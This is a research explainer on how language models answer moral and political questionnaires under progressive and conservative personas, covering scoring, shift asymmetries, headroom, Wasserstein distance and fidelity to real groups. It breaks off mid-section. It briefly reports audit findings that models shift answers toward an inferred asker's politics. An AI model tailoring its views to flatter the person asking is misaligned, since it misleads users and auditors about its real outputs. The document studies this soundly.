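# How Language Models Answer Value Surveys Under Progressive and Conservative Personas

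## What a persona-prompted value survey is

In a persona-prompted value survey, researchers give a moral or political questionnaire to a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and tell it to answer as a particular sort of person. That instruction, for example "You are a conservative person", is the persona prompt. The researchers also ask the same questions without a persona (the default run) and measure how far the answers move between the two (the shift). In many of these experiments, a conservative persona shifts the answers much further than a progressive one does. Researchers disagree over whether this is a sign of political bias or simply follows from where the default answers lie.

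### One trial

In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) tested seven downloadable models. Their prompt began with an instruction to judge a statement and reply only with "Strongly agree", "Agree", "Disagree" or "Strongly disagree". The statement followed, and then the line "Respond taking on the perspective of the following persona" with a description of the persona. For the default run, the researchers removed the persona.

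A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and choosing among them. Bernardelle and colleagues blocked every token that could not belong to one of the four answers and had the model choose the most likely of the rest. This is a strict form of forced choice, because the model can't refuse or explain its answer. Other researchers ask without blocking tokens and repeat the request if the model refuses. In *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, an audit of seven chatbots by the Washington think tank Brookings, testers repeated the request up to five times when a chatbot declined. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused repeatedly.

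Researchers then convert the answer to a number. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) score strong agreement as +2, agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and strong disagreement as −2. They reverse the sign if agreeing with the statement is the left-wing answer, so a positive score always indicates a right-wing answer.

Take the statement that the rich pay too much tax, where agreement is the right-wing answer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model answered it like this:

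| Condition | Persona in the prompt | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default run | none | Disagree | −1 |
| Progressive | "a progressive person" | Strongly disagree | −2 |
| Conservative | "a conservative person" | Agree | +1 |

The progressive persona moved the score one point to the left and the conservative persona moved it two points to the right, although each moved the answer by only one option. The move from "Disagree" to "Agree" counts as two points because the list has no middle option, so the scores skip zero. The progressive persona also couldn't have moved the answer any further left, because "Strongly disagree" is the last option on that side. Both effects come from the scoring and would occur whatever the model's politics.

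A full experiment gives the model a whole questionnaire, often many times, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, had GPT-4 answer as an "average American", an "average left-wing American" and an "average right-wing American". They collected 200 rounds for each, shuffling the questions between rounds, and found that the averages settled after about 100. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, instead recorded the probability that the model gave to each listed option, which yields a distribution of answers from one prompt.

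Persona prompts vary widely. *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) used one line, "Respond as an American liberal Democrat", and its conservative Republican counterpart. Santurkar and colleagues tried three methods: giving the group as the answer to an earlier survey question, stating it in a short biographical reply, and telling the model to pretend to be a member. Bernardelle and colleagues took 200,000 brief descriptions of invented people, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach, and added the label "left-libertarian" or "right-authoritarian" to each.

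The baseline also varies between studies. Kozlowski and colleagues used two, an empty instruction and "Respond as a helpful AI assistant". Bernardelle and colleagues ran the questionnaire with no persona, but they measured the effect of their political labels against the answers given under the same 200,000 descriptions without a label. Motoki and colleagues used an "average American" as their baseline, which is itself a persona. A reported shift is hard to interpret without knowing which baseline it was measured against.

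Törnberg and Schimmel ran a related experiment. They kept the model's role unchanged and added an asker cue, a sentence about the person asking the question, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view". If the model's answers change, it may be adjusting to its audience, whereas a model whose answers change under a persona prompt is following instructions.

Models can follow such prompts because of how they are trained. In pre-training, a model learns to predict upcoming tokens in a very large body of text. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) describes instruction tuning as further training on human-written examples of good output or on examples of correctly followed instructions. Many models also go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward is a prediction of which response people would prefer.

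### The questionnaires

The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* of Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek (2008) measures how much weight a person puts on five "foundations" of morality: care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. It has 32 items, two of which only check whether respondents are paying attention. In the first half, respondents rate from 0 to 5 how relevant something is to their judgments of right and wrong, for instance whether a person acted cruelly (care). In the second half, they rate from 0 to 5 how much they agree with statements, for instance that every child needs to learn respect for authority. Each foundation's score is the sum of six ratings, so it ranges from 0 to 30.

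Politically moderate Americans average 20.2 on care, 20.5 on fairness, 16.0 on loyalty, 16.5 on authority and 12.6 on purity. Liberals generally score a bit higher on care and fairness and much lower on the other three, and conservatives generally show the opposite pattern. The questionnaire therefore gives no single left–right score. To tell whether a persona moved a model to the right, a researcher has to check whether the care and fairness scores fell and the other three rose.

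The Political Compass Test is an online quiz of 62 statements, each with the four answers described above. It places the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. For example, the claim that people are freer where markets are freer belongs to the economic axis, and the claim that a mother may have a career but owes her first duty to the home belongs to the social axis. The result is a point in a square, and compound labels such as "left-libertarian" come from its position on the two axes.

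The third source of questions is the American Trends Panel, run by the US polling organisation Pew Research Center. Pew's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) describes it as a nationally representative panel of randomly selected US adults. The late August 2026 wave had 5,166 respondents. In one item from 2021, respondents rated how good or bad it is for society that fewer Americans belong to an organised religion, on a five-point scale from very good to very bad.

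These questions are useful because they come with human answers. Santurkar and colleagues took 1,498 questions from 15 survey waves run between 2017 and 2021, and calculated how the US public and each of 60 groups, including Democrats and Republicans, had answered them. They could then compare a model's answers with people's directly, without first deciding which answers were left-wing. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the ordered options to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone in a group picked "a great deal", a model that picks "a fair amount" is closer to the group than a model that picks "not at all".

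Pew also publishes a short Political Typology Quiz, which draws on the 2021 wave and sorts people into nine groups. Motoki and colleagues used it, as did Brookings.

### Progressive, liberal, left and Democrat

Researchers use "Democrat", "liberal" and "progressive" for what looks like the same side, but the words are not synonyms. "Democrat" names a party. Pew's panellists report their party and their ideology in separate questions, with ideology on a five-step scale from very conservative to very liberal, so a respondent can be both a Democrat and a conservative. In the United States, "liberal" is the general word for people left of centre, and "progressive" is usually narrower. In Pew's typology, the Progressive Left is the leftmost of nine groups, followed by Establishment Liberals and Democratic Mainstays.

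Of the four terms, "left" varies the most in meaning. On the Political Compass it refers only to economics, so a person can be both left-wing and authoritarian. Motoki and colleagues counted Americans in the Pew data as left-wing if they rated their feelings toward Joe Biden at least 70 out of 100 and toward Donald Trump no more than 15. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) used party instead, comparing models with self-identified Democrats and Republicans and excluding independents.

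Many prompts avoid choosing between an ideological label and a party label by joining the two, as in "liberal Democrat" or "progressive Democrat". A joined label describes a more definite person, but it makes it impossible to tell whether the ideology or the party affected the model's answers. Pew's ideology question uses "liberal" as the counterpart of "conservative", so an experiment that compares "progressive" with "conservative" arguably pairs a label for one side's outer group with a label for the whole of the other side.

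### Why researchers run these surveys

One purpose is to audit a model for political lean. Such audits now matter in practice. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, note that the White House mandated "ideologically neutral" AI for government contractors in July 2025, and that AI companies now tune their models against neutrality tests. Auditors can use personas as reference points. In a study of GPT-3.5 that preceded their work on GPT-4, Motoki and co-authors compared the model's default answers with the answers it gave as a Democrat and as a Republican, and concluded that it leaned left. In a design like that, unequal shifts are evidence of lean, because if the answers move only a little under one persona and a lot under the other, the default answers were already close to the first persona's. But if a one-line instruction moves a model from the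 left half of a scale to the right half, the default score is a poor guide to what people who give that instruction will read.

The other purpose is to use models as stand-ins for human respondents, for example to simulate a survey. These personas can be detailed. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) includes a college-educated White man in his thirties who rarely follows politics. He is somewhat more conservative on climate than most people who share his general politics, and noticeably more liberal on regulating banks. The model answers each question in his role.

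In a simulation, the size of a shift matters only because it determines how closely the persona's answers match those of the real group. If a model's default answers are closer to those of real progressives than to those of real conservatives, an accurate conservative persona has to shift them further than an accurate progressive one. A persona that shifts answers too little or too far could give a simulated electorate conservatives who are too mild or too extreme. Overshooting is a real concern because, in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), persona prompts moved answers on two versions of an established value questionnaire roughly 3 to 3.5 times as far as the corresponding human groups differ. A simulation can also get the overall level of an answer badly wrong. On one question in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), 55.1% of people answered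 that they were "hardly" or "not at all" interested, compared with 5.2% and 7.6% of the respondents that two models simulated.

### Where the default run usually lies

Recent default runs mostly show a left lean, meaning answers closer to those of progressives than to those of conservatives. All six models that Törnberg and Schimmel audited in April 2026 leaned left, and all seven of Bernardelle and colleagues' models answered mainly from the left-libertarian quarter of the compass across their unlabelled personas. Stray and colleagues had people rate free-text answers to political questions, and liberal raters approved of the default answers from GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama Maverick more than conservative raters did, though the lean varied by issue. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models the Moral Foundations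 Questionnaire without a persona. They averaged 4.1 per item on care and 4.4 on fairness, compared with about 3.4 on each for moderate Americans, and were only slightly below the moderates on the other three foundations. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, is the main exception among the large commercial models, but its results are inconsistent. Its average on *PoliticsBench* (2026), a role-play test, was slightly to the right but not distinguishable from zero, while the other seven models scored clearly to the left. In the Brookings audit, Grok moved right on the Political Compass but still came out as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz. Comparisons of progressive and conservative persona shifts therefore have to account for the fact that most models start near the progressive position, with little headroom (scale left to move along) beyond it, and must cross the middle to reach the conservative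 one.

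## How a shift and an asymmetry are calculated

Algebra can show how much asymmetry a default near the progressive position produces. On a scale where higher numbers are more conservative, let N be the average score in the default run, P the average under a progressive persona and C the average under a conservative persona. The progressive shift is P − N and the conservative shift is C − N. If both personas work as intended, P is below N and C is above it, so the progressive shift is negative and the conservative shift is positive.

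The asymmetry is the difference in size between the two shifts:

asymmetry = (C − N) − (N − P) = C + P − 2N

The midpoint between the two persona scores is (C + P) / 2, so the asymmetry is twice the distance from the default to that midpoint. A positive asymmetry means only that the default is closer to the progressive persona's score than to the conservative persona's. Saying that a model's default is closer to its progressive persona is therefore the same as saying that the model moves further under the conservative one. To learn more from the asymmetry, researchers need to compare the three scores with outside data, such as the answers of real progressives and conservatives.

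N counts twice in the formula, so the asymmetry depends heavily on the default. Suppose P is 1.5 and C is 4.0. The asymmetry is then 1.5 with a default of 2.0, 0.5 with a default of 2.5, and zero with a default of 2.75. Studies with different baselines can therefore disagree about the asymmetry even when their personas give the same answers.

The formula also relies on each persona moving the answers in its own direction, which doesn't always happen. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) had models choose which of two groups of people to save, and added short cues in favour of one group or the other. Of the statistically significant effects, 17.7% were backfires, meaning the choices moved away from the group the cue favoured. If a progressive persona backfires and raises the score from 2.0 to 2.2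 while the conservative persona raises it to 4.0, the formula gives 2.2, but the sizes of the shifts, 0.2 and 2.0, differ by 1.8. Researchers should therefore report shifts with their signs.

### A worked example

If N = 2.0, P = 1.5 and C = 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most conservative answer, the progressive shift is P − N = −0.5 and the conservative shift is C − N = +2.0. The conservative shift is four times as large.

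The asymmetry is smaller when each shift is measured as a share of its headroom, which is how far the score can move in that direction before it reaches the end of the scale. From 2.0, the score can fall by 1.0 or rise by 3.0. The progressive persona lowered it by 0.5, or 50% of the headroom, and the conservative persona raised it by 2.0, or 67%. The conservative persona's shift is still larger on this measure, but only by about a third.

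Suppose that real progressives average 1.6 on the same questions and real conservatives average 3.4. A model that starts from 2.0 and imitates both groups perfectly would shift by −0.4 as a progressive and +1.4 as a conservative, so the conservative shift would be 3.5 times as large. Accurate role-play would therefore produce most of the fourfold difference.

| Measure | Progressive persona | Conservative persona | Ratio |
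|---|---|---|---|
| Size of shift | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Share of headroom used | 50% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Shift a perfect imitator would need | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Overshoot past the real group | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6.0 |

The model looks far more responsive to the conservative instruction when measured by raw shifts, but nearly even-handed when measured by headroom shares. The human averages show that accurate imitation would also produce lopsided shifts. They also show that the model's conservative persona is much more conservative than real conservatives, an error the other two measures miss, while its progressive persona is about right.

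The human averages also allow a researcher to split the asymmetry into parts. Writing Hp for the real progressives' average and Hc for the real conservatives':

asymmetry = (Hc + Hp − 2N) + (C − Hc) + (P − Hp)

In the example, the asymmetry is 1.5 = 1.0 + 0.6 − 0.1. The 1.0 depends only on where the default lies between the two real groups, so the persona prompts don't affect it. The other 0.5 comes from errors in the portrayals. Listing these errors separately is useful because they can cancel. If a model exaggerated both sides by 0.6, the errors would add nothing to the asymmetry.

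Dividing by headroom also has weaknesses. It measures a shift against the distance to the end of the scale, which real groups rarely reach. In the example, real conservatives are only 47% of the way from the default to the top. It also magnifies trivial shifts when the default is close to an end. From a default of 1.1, a downward shift of 0.05 uses half of the headroom.

Published results show the same disagreement between measures. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial models a 70-item political quiz under personas written as paragraph-long statements of belief. They measured displacement, how far a model moves from its default, and proximity, how far its answers remain from the extreme the persona points to. The hardline economic-right persona displaced the models further than the radical economic-left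 one (52.0 against 37.8, on 0–100 scales), but the models ended nearer the extreme under the left persona (7.9 away, against 11.5). Bućan and colleagues call the effect geometric, because six of the seven models started in the left-progressive quarter of the political map and had further to move to the right.

That explanation works well for the economic axis but less well for the authority-liberty axis. The models started at about 56, slightly on the liberty side. The authoritarian persona moved them 49.9 points, or 89% of the headroom in that direction, and the libertarian persona moved them 29.3 points, or 67%. The starting point can explain why the shift toward authority was larger, but not why the authoritarian persona finished about 6 points from its end of the scale while the libertarian persona finished about 15 points from the other end.

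### Steerability indices

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, proposed a pair of indices, one for each direction on a trait. They put statements typical of the trait into the model's instructions as principles to follow and then asked yes-or-no questions about other statements. Their "steering capacity" is headroom under another name: the Wasserstein distance between the model's default behaviour and the behaviour it would show if every answer pointed in the chosen direction. The index for a direction is:

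index = (capacity before steering − capacity left after steering) / distance between the two extremes

The index runs from −1 to 1 and is negative when steering moves answers away from the intended extreme. In the worked example, with the ends of the scale as the extremes, the progressive index is (1.0 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.125 and the conservative index is (3.0 − 1.0) / 4 = 0.5. The ratio is still 4 because both indices are divided by the full length of the scale. This division makes different questionnaires comparable, but it doesn't correct for unequal room to move in each direction. A model that starts at 2.0 can't score above 0.25 in the progressive direction, however well it follows the prompt.

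Miehling and colleagues note that an off-center default and real resistance to steering can each lower an index, and that some defaults leave almost no capacity on one side. For instance, Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini answered almost entirely at one end of openness to experience before any steering. A reader can tell the two causes apart only if the capacity appears beside the index.

### Wasserstein distance and its floor

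Averages hide the spread of opinion within a group, so many researchers compare whole distributions of answers. Santurkar and colleagues number the ordered options 1, 2, 3 and so on, give a final hedging option such as "about the same" the average value of the others, and leave out refusals. They then divide the Wasserstein distance between two distributions by the largest distance possible, which is the number of options minus one. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if one group's answers all fall at one end of the scale and the other group's all fall at the other end. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an alignment score built on this distance as the standard metric in the field.

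Consider a question with four options, which a group of progressives answers in the proportions 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%. A model picks the first option every time. To turn its answers into the group's, 25% of them have to move one step, 10% two steps and 5% three steps, so the distance is 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.60, or 0.20 after division by 3. The other fixed answers do worse:

| Model's fixed answer | Distance to the group | Divided by 3 |
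|---|---|---|
| First option | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Second option | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Third option | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Fourth option | 2.40 | 0.80 |

The best fixed answer is always the group's median. Here that is the first option, because more than half of the group chose it. A model that always gives this answer gets 0.20 on this question, and only a model that spreads its answers across the options can get lower.

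This floor makes movement toward a group that the model already resembles look smaller. Suppose the default answer is the second option and a group of conservatives answers in the reverse of the progressives' proportions: 5%, 10%, 25% and 60%. A progressive persona moves the answer one step left, and the distance to the progressives falls from 0.80 to 0.60. A conservative persona moves it one step right, and the distance to the conservatives falls from 1.50 to 0.80. Both personas move the answer by one option, but the second reduction is three and a half times the first. This is because the step left brings the answer closer to 60% of progressives and farther from 40%, a net gain of 20 percentage points. The step right brings it closer to 85% of conservatives and farther from 15%, a net gain of 70 points.

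A more progressive answer can even count as movement away from progressives. If 40%, 35%, 15% and 10% of the progressives had chosen the four options, in order, their median would be the second option, and moving from there to the more progressive first option would increase the distance from 0.75 to 0.95.

The floor matters because models tend to repeat their answers. Törnberg and Schimmel took one answer per question in their main experiment, and when they ran it four times, the model usually gave the same letter each time. Recording the probability of each option, as Santurkar and colleagues did, helps only if the model spreads the probability across several options. In their data, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 expressed more than 99% approval of Joe Biden, far more than any large group of Americans does.

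One remedy is to calculate the floor for each question and measure the share of the avoidable distance that each persona removed. In the mirror-image example, the progressive persona removed all of it (0.20 of 0.20) and the conservative persona removed 78% (0.70 of 0.90). The progressive persona therefore has the larger effect by this measure, although the conservative persona removed more distance in absolute terms.

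### Log-odds and effect sizes

Some studies report the share of answers that are conservative instead of an average score. Shares have ends too, at 0% and 100%, and statisticians often convert them to log-odds: the natural logarithm of the share divided by its complement. A share of 50% has log-odds of 0, a share of 10% has −2.2 and a share of 90% has +2.2. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, give the relation between the two scales. If the default share is p and a persona adds h to the log-odds, then:

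change in share = p(1 − p)(eʰ − 1) / (1 − p + p·eʰ)

As h grows, the change approaches 1 − p, which is the headroom. Under this formula, pushes of equal size on the log-odds scale can produce unequal shifts. If 10% of default answers are conservative, a push of +2 raises the share to about 45%, a gain of 35 percentage points, while a push of −2 lowers it to about 1.5%, a loss of 8.5 points. The first shift is about four times as large as the second.

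Neither percentage points nor log-odds is the right scale in general, and the choice between them can reverse a result. In one case from Blandfort and colleagues, DeepSeek chose one of two age groups 47% of the time by default. Adding a sentence about which group a helpful assistant would favour lowered that share to 2% or raised it to 95%, depending on the group named. The upward shift is slightly larger in percentage points (48 against 45), but the downward shift is clearly larger in log-odds (about 3.8 against 3.1).

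The identity C + P − 2N holds on any scale, including log-odds. But Blandfort and colleagues use an outside reference, an even split between the two options. Their results show that shifts can be unequal even when the default is centred, so the starting point may not explain every asymmetry. On two of their three benchmarks, around 40% of the cases whose default was statistically indistinguishable from 50% still showed a significant asymmetry. Across all three, the default's distance from 50% accounted for at most 17% of the variation in the size of the asymmetry. Most of their cues were one-sentence nudges and few concerned politics, so the 17% figure may not carry over to partisan personas.

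Log-odds become unreliable near 0% and 100%, where they approach negative and positive infinity. The usual fix, which Blandfort and colleagues use, is to add half an answer to each count. A model that gives no conservative answers then has log-odds of −3.7 after 20 runs and −6.0 after 200, so the apparent size of a shift depends partly on the number of runs. Ren and colleagues found a related problem when they tested whether an extra instruction could cancel a persona's side effects. In six cases where the persona had driven a share to 100%, the instruction counted as successful when measured in log-odds, although it had removed only 15% to 60% of the effect in percentage points.

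Another common measure is Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores around their average. Suppose the scores in the worked example have a standard deviation of 0.5 in the default run, 0.3 under the progressive persona and 1.0 under the conservative one. Pooling the default run's standard deviation with each persona's gives d = −1.2 for the progressive shift and +2.5 for the conservative shift. The ratio of the conservative shift to the progressive one drops from 4 to about 2, only because the progressive answers were more uniform than the conservative ones.

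A large d can therefore reflect a large shift or a small spread. In the study by Bernardelle and colleagues, one model's shift of 2.83 points gave a d of 3.94, while another's shift of 4.67 points gave a d of 2.88. Significance tests help even less here, because with 200,000 matched personas every comparison produced a very small p-value. The researchers therefore base their interpretation on the sizes of the shifts.

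### Why ratios are fragile

Ratios are popular because they are easy to quote, but they are unstable when the smaller shift is close to zero. If the default stays at 2.0 and the conservative score at 4.0, a progressive score of 1.9 gives a ratio of 20 and a score of 1.95 gives a ratio of 40. A difference of 0.05 points, well within the noise of many questionnaires, can therefore double the ratio. At a progressive score of 2.0, the ratio is undefined. Over the same range, the asymmetry rises only from 1.9 to 2.0.

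Törnberg and Schimmel's replications show a stable asymmetry but an unstable ratio. Their published ratio of 8 to 1 for asker cues compares how far each cue moves answers toward its own party. A second analysis, which measures both cues by distance to Democrats, gives about 13 to 1. On that second measure, the average change under the progressive cue was −0.010 in the original run and 0.000 over four runs, so the four runs give no meaningful ratio. The change under the conservative cue was almost the same in both cases (0.148 and 0.150), and the difference between the two cues was nearly as steady (0.159 and 0.150). The size of the ratio depends mostly on how close the smaller change is to zero.

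### What a study should report

Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by publishing the underlying numbers. From the default score, both persona scores and the ends of the scale, a reader can calculate every shift, the asymmetry and the headroom on each side. With the real groups' averages on the same questions, the reader can also see how far an accurate imitator would have moved and which persona overshoots. The worked example requires seven numbers: 2.0, 1.5, 4.0, 1, 5, 1.6 and 3.4. Studies that use Wasserstein distance should also report the floor for each group, and those that use Cohen's d should report the standard deviations. Bućan and colleagues also recommend reporting displacement and proximity together, but they measure proximity to the end of a scale, so judging realism still requires a human reference.

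The gap between the two persona scores, C − P, is also worth reporting because it doesn't depend on the default. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar gap, between answers to questions worded in opposing political directions. Averaged over ten models, it was 0.74 points on a five-point scale when only the terminology differed and 1.14 points when the questions carried opposing premises. The gap between personas can't show an asymmetry, but comparing it with the gap between real groups shows whether the model exaggerates their differences. In the worked example, the personas are 2.5 points apart and the real groups 1.8, so the model overstates the political divide by 39%.

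## Moral questionnaires answered as a progressive and as a conservative

To answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire accurately as a progressive or a conservative, a language model has to raise some scores and lower others by the amounts psychologists have measured in real liberals and conservatives.

### The human pattern

Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, used four methods to compare how liberals and conservatives weigh care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They asked 1,613 adults how relevant various concerns were to their moral judgments, and had 2,212 Americans rate moral statements. They asked several thousand website visitors how much money they would want for acts such as kicking a dog or renouncing their citizenship. They also counted words linked to each foundation in sermons from liberal and conservative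 churches. With every method, liberals put care and fairness well ahead of the other three, while conservatives weighted all five more evenly. The researchers call care and fairness the "individualizing" foundations, because they protect individuals, and the other three "binding", because they hold groups together.

These are differences of degree, since people across the political spectrum rated care and fairness as very relevant. When the researchers in the money study controlled for religious attendance, age, gender and education, conservatives were marginally more reluctant than liberals to violate those two foundations. A conservative persona that is indifferent to cruelty would therefore be inaccurate.

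*The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012) gives the average scores of the 2,212 Americans. The table combines their relevance and agreement ratings and compares them with the average of the 15 models' default runs in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*. All scores run from 0 to 5.

| Foundation | Real liberals | Real conservatives | Models' default | Shift needed to match liberals | Shift needed to match conservatives |
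|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.77 | 3.21 | 4.11 | −0.34 | −0.90 |
| Fairness | 3.77 | 3.08 | 4.41 | −0.64 | −1.33 |
| Loyalty | 2.23 | 2.52 | 2.53 | −0.30 | −0.01 |
| Authority | 2.42 | 3.23 | 2.55 | −0.13 | +0.68 |
| Purity | 1.98 | 3.03 | 1.95 | +0.03 | +1.08 |
| Average size | | | | 0.29 | 0.80 |

To match human conservatives, a persona would have to shift these models' default scores nearly three times as far as it would to match human liberals. More than half of that larger shift would be a drop in the care and fairness scores, which by default are higher than even the liberals'. These figures are approximate because the human respondents were volunteers who answered a slightly different version of the questionnaire.

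The 2012 study also gave people a task similar to the persona prompt, asking them to answer some of the questions as "a typical liberal" or "a typical conservative" would. Across the ten scores (relevance and agreement for each foundation), their portrayals of liberals differed from real liberals' averages by a mean of 0.14 points. Their portrayals of conservatives were off by 0.57, mostly because they exaggerated how conservatives differ from liberals. Part of this gap arose because over half the participants were liberals, who were the least accurate. But conservatives also underestimated how much other conservatives care about harm and fairness. Unequal fidelity, meaning that one persona resembles its real group less closely than the other does, therefore occurs in people as well as in language models.

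### Early experiments

The first experiments tested whether models could reproduce this pattern. In *Moral Mimicry* (2022), Gabriel Simmons gave models from the GPT-3 family short moral scenarios and a political identity. According to *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* (Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues, 2025), the model had to judge an action justifiable or unjustifiable from that political perspective and then argue for its verdict. Under a liberal or conservative identity, the arguments drew more heavily on the foundations associated with that group. This is evidence that the shifts went in the right direction, but it doesn't establish whether they were equal in size or whether the arguments resembled those of real partisans.

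Abdulhai and colleagues, in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), gave models the questionnaire itself and compared their scores with those of human groups. They then searched for prompts that would push a model toward a chosen foundation. These prompts changed the model's behaviour on a separate task as well as its questionnaire scores. As in Simmons's work, conservative prompts brought out a stronger emphasis on authority. The experiment tested whether a moral profile can be steered, and it does not show whether one political side is harder to portray.

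### Comparing personas with real liberals and conservatives

Münker (2025), in *Political Bias in LLMs*, measured fidelity directly. He tested 12 models with downloadable weights, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen. Each model answered under a conservative, liberal or moderate persona, or with no persona. The persona prompt was a single line, such as "You are a politically and ethically Conservative". Each model answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 50 times per condition, one question at a time, for a total of 2,400 questionnaires. Münker compared the answers with three human samples: the 1,613 adults from 2009, 7,226 Americans and 478 South Koreans.

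The liberal personas were 0.665 away from real liberals on average, and the conservative personas were 0.972 away from real conservatives. The gap appears in all three human samples:

| Human sample | Liberal persona to real liberals | Conservative persona to real conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 adults | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Americans | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| South Koreans | 0.76 | 1.12 |

The size of these distances is hard to interpret because the paper calls them mean squared errors in one place and absolute differences in another, though lower is better in both cases. The pattern also has exceptions, as the conservative persona was the better match for the American sample in three of the 12 models (Llama 2 70B, Phi-3 14B and Gemma 7B). Larger models weren't consistently more accurate than smaller ones.

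In most of the models, the moderate persona came closer to real American conservatives than the conservative persona did. Llama 3 70B was 0.86 away from them as a moderate and 1.50 away as a conservative. That would happen if the conservative personas gave more extreme answers than real conservatives do. But Münker gives only one distance for each persona and human group, so his results don't show which foundations the personas got wrong or in which direction.

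Münker takes the smaller distance for the liberal persona as a sign of left-leaning bias. The data don't establish this, because both distances measure role-played answers, and a model with perfectly central default answers could still portray conservatives poorly. His study is evidence that the liberal persona was more accurate, but he doesn't report how far each persona moved the answers from the default run, so it isn't evidence that one moved them further than the other.

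Smith-Vaniz and colleagues had four models rate their agreement with the moral statements from a 2009 study: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, an open model with few safety restrictions. They ran every model except Wizard-Vicuna at two settings of randomness. In the explicit condition, the prompt told the models to answer from the perspective of someone with a liberal or conservative ideology "while not centering or emphasizing this theme". In another condition, the models played invented people whose traits are common among liberals or conservatives in Pew's surveys. Each side had 14 short biographies, including one of a 61-year-old Protestant who owns a hardware store in small-town Iowa. The human comparison group was the 2009 study's sample of 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives.

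The table gives the pooled results for the four models. "Error" is the persona's score minus the real group's score. Some plus and minus signs in the published table contradict each other, so this table uses the signs implied by the other published entries.

| Foundation | Shift, liberal prompt | Shift, conservative prompt | Error, liberal prompt | Error, conservative prompt | Error, liberal biographies | Error, conservative biographies |
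|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | +0.04 | +0.07 | +0.22 | +0.80 | +0.29 | +0.56 |
| Fairness | −0.20 | −0.34 | +0.09 | +0.63 | −0.07 | +0.29 |
| Loyalty | −0.76 | +0.13 | +0.20 | +0.80 | −0.16 | +1.13 |
| Authority | −1.59 | −0.04 | −0.29 | +0.44 | −0.54 | +1.38 |
| Purity | −1.67 | −0.16 | +0.03 | +0.49 | −0.15 | +1.38 |
| Average size | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.95 |

The two personas differed in fidelity and in how far they shifted the answers. The liberal prompt moved the answers more than five times as far as the conservative prompt, the reverse of the usual pattern. The conservative prompt made a statistically significant difference only on fairness. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues suggest that the models' default reasoning resembles the models' own idea of conservatism.

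Acquiescence, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, is at least as plausible an explanation. In the default run, the models agreed more strongly than both real liberals and real conservatives on all five foundations, including care and fairness, where conservatives score lower than liberals. On loyalty, authority and purity, agreement is the conservative answer. A model that agrees with nearly everything will therefore look conservative on those three foundations, and its answers will have to change a lot to match a liberal persona. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues note that they can't tell whether the high scores reflect a general habit of the models or the prompt, which required a number without any reasoning.

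This problem affects the default scores in the first table less. Half of those questions asked how relevant a concern was, which leaves less room for agreeing with a statement, and the models had to explain their ratings. The two studies also used different models, so the format may not account for the whole difference. Still, the comparison is a reason not to treat a larger conservative shift as a fixed property of language models.

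The fidelity result is closer to Münker's. The liberal prompt lowered the average error from 0.88 in the default run to 0.16, while the conservative prompt lowered it only from 0.70 to 0.63. The biographies made the conservative portrayals worse, mainly because they raised authority and purity scores far above those of real conservatives. The errors on those two foundations were 2.6 and 2.3 standard deviations, the largest differences between models and people in the study.

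The individual numbers warrant caution, partly because pooling four models can hide differences between them. The loyalty scores are especially weak evidence, because people's answers to the loyalty statements barely correlated with one another in the 2009 study (a reliability of 0.24, where 1 is perfect). But the conservative prompt had the larger error on every foundation, so the overall result doesn't depend on loyalty.

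### Separating persona effects from noise

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so part of any measured shift may be chance. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* separates this chance variation from the effect of the persona. The researchers asked 15 models the 30 scored questions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire under each of 100 general persona descriptions, and repeated each combination ten times at a low randomness setting.

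They defined two quantities:

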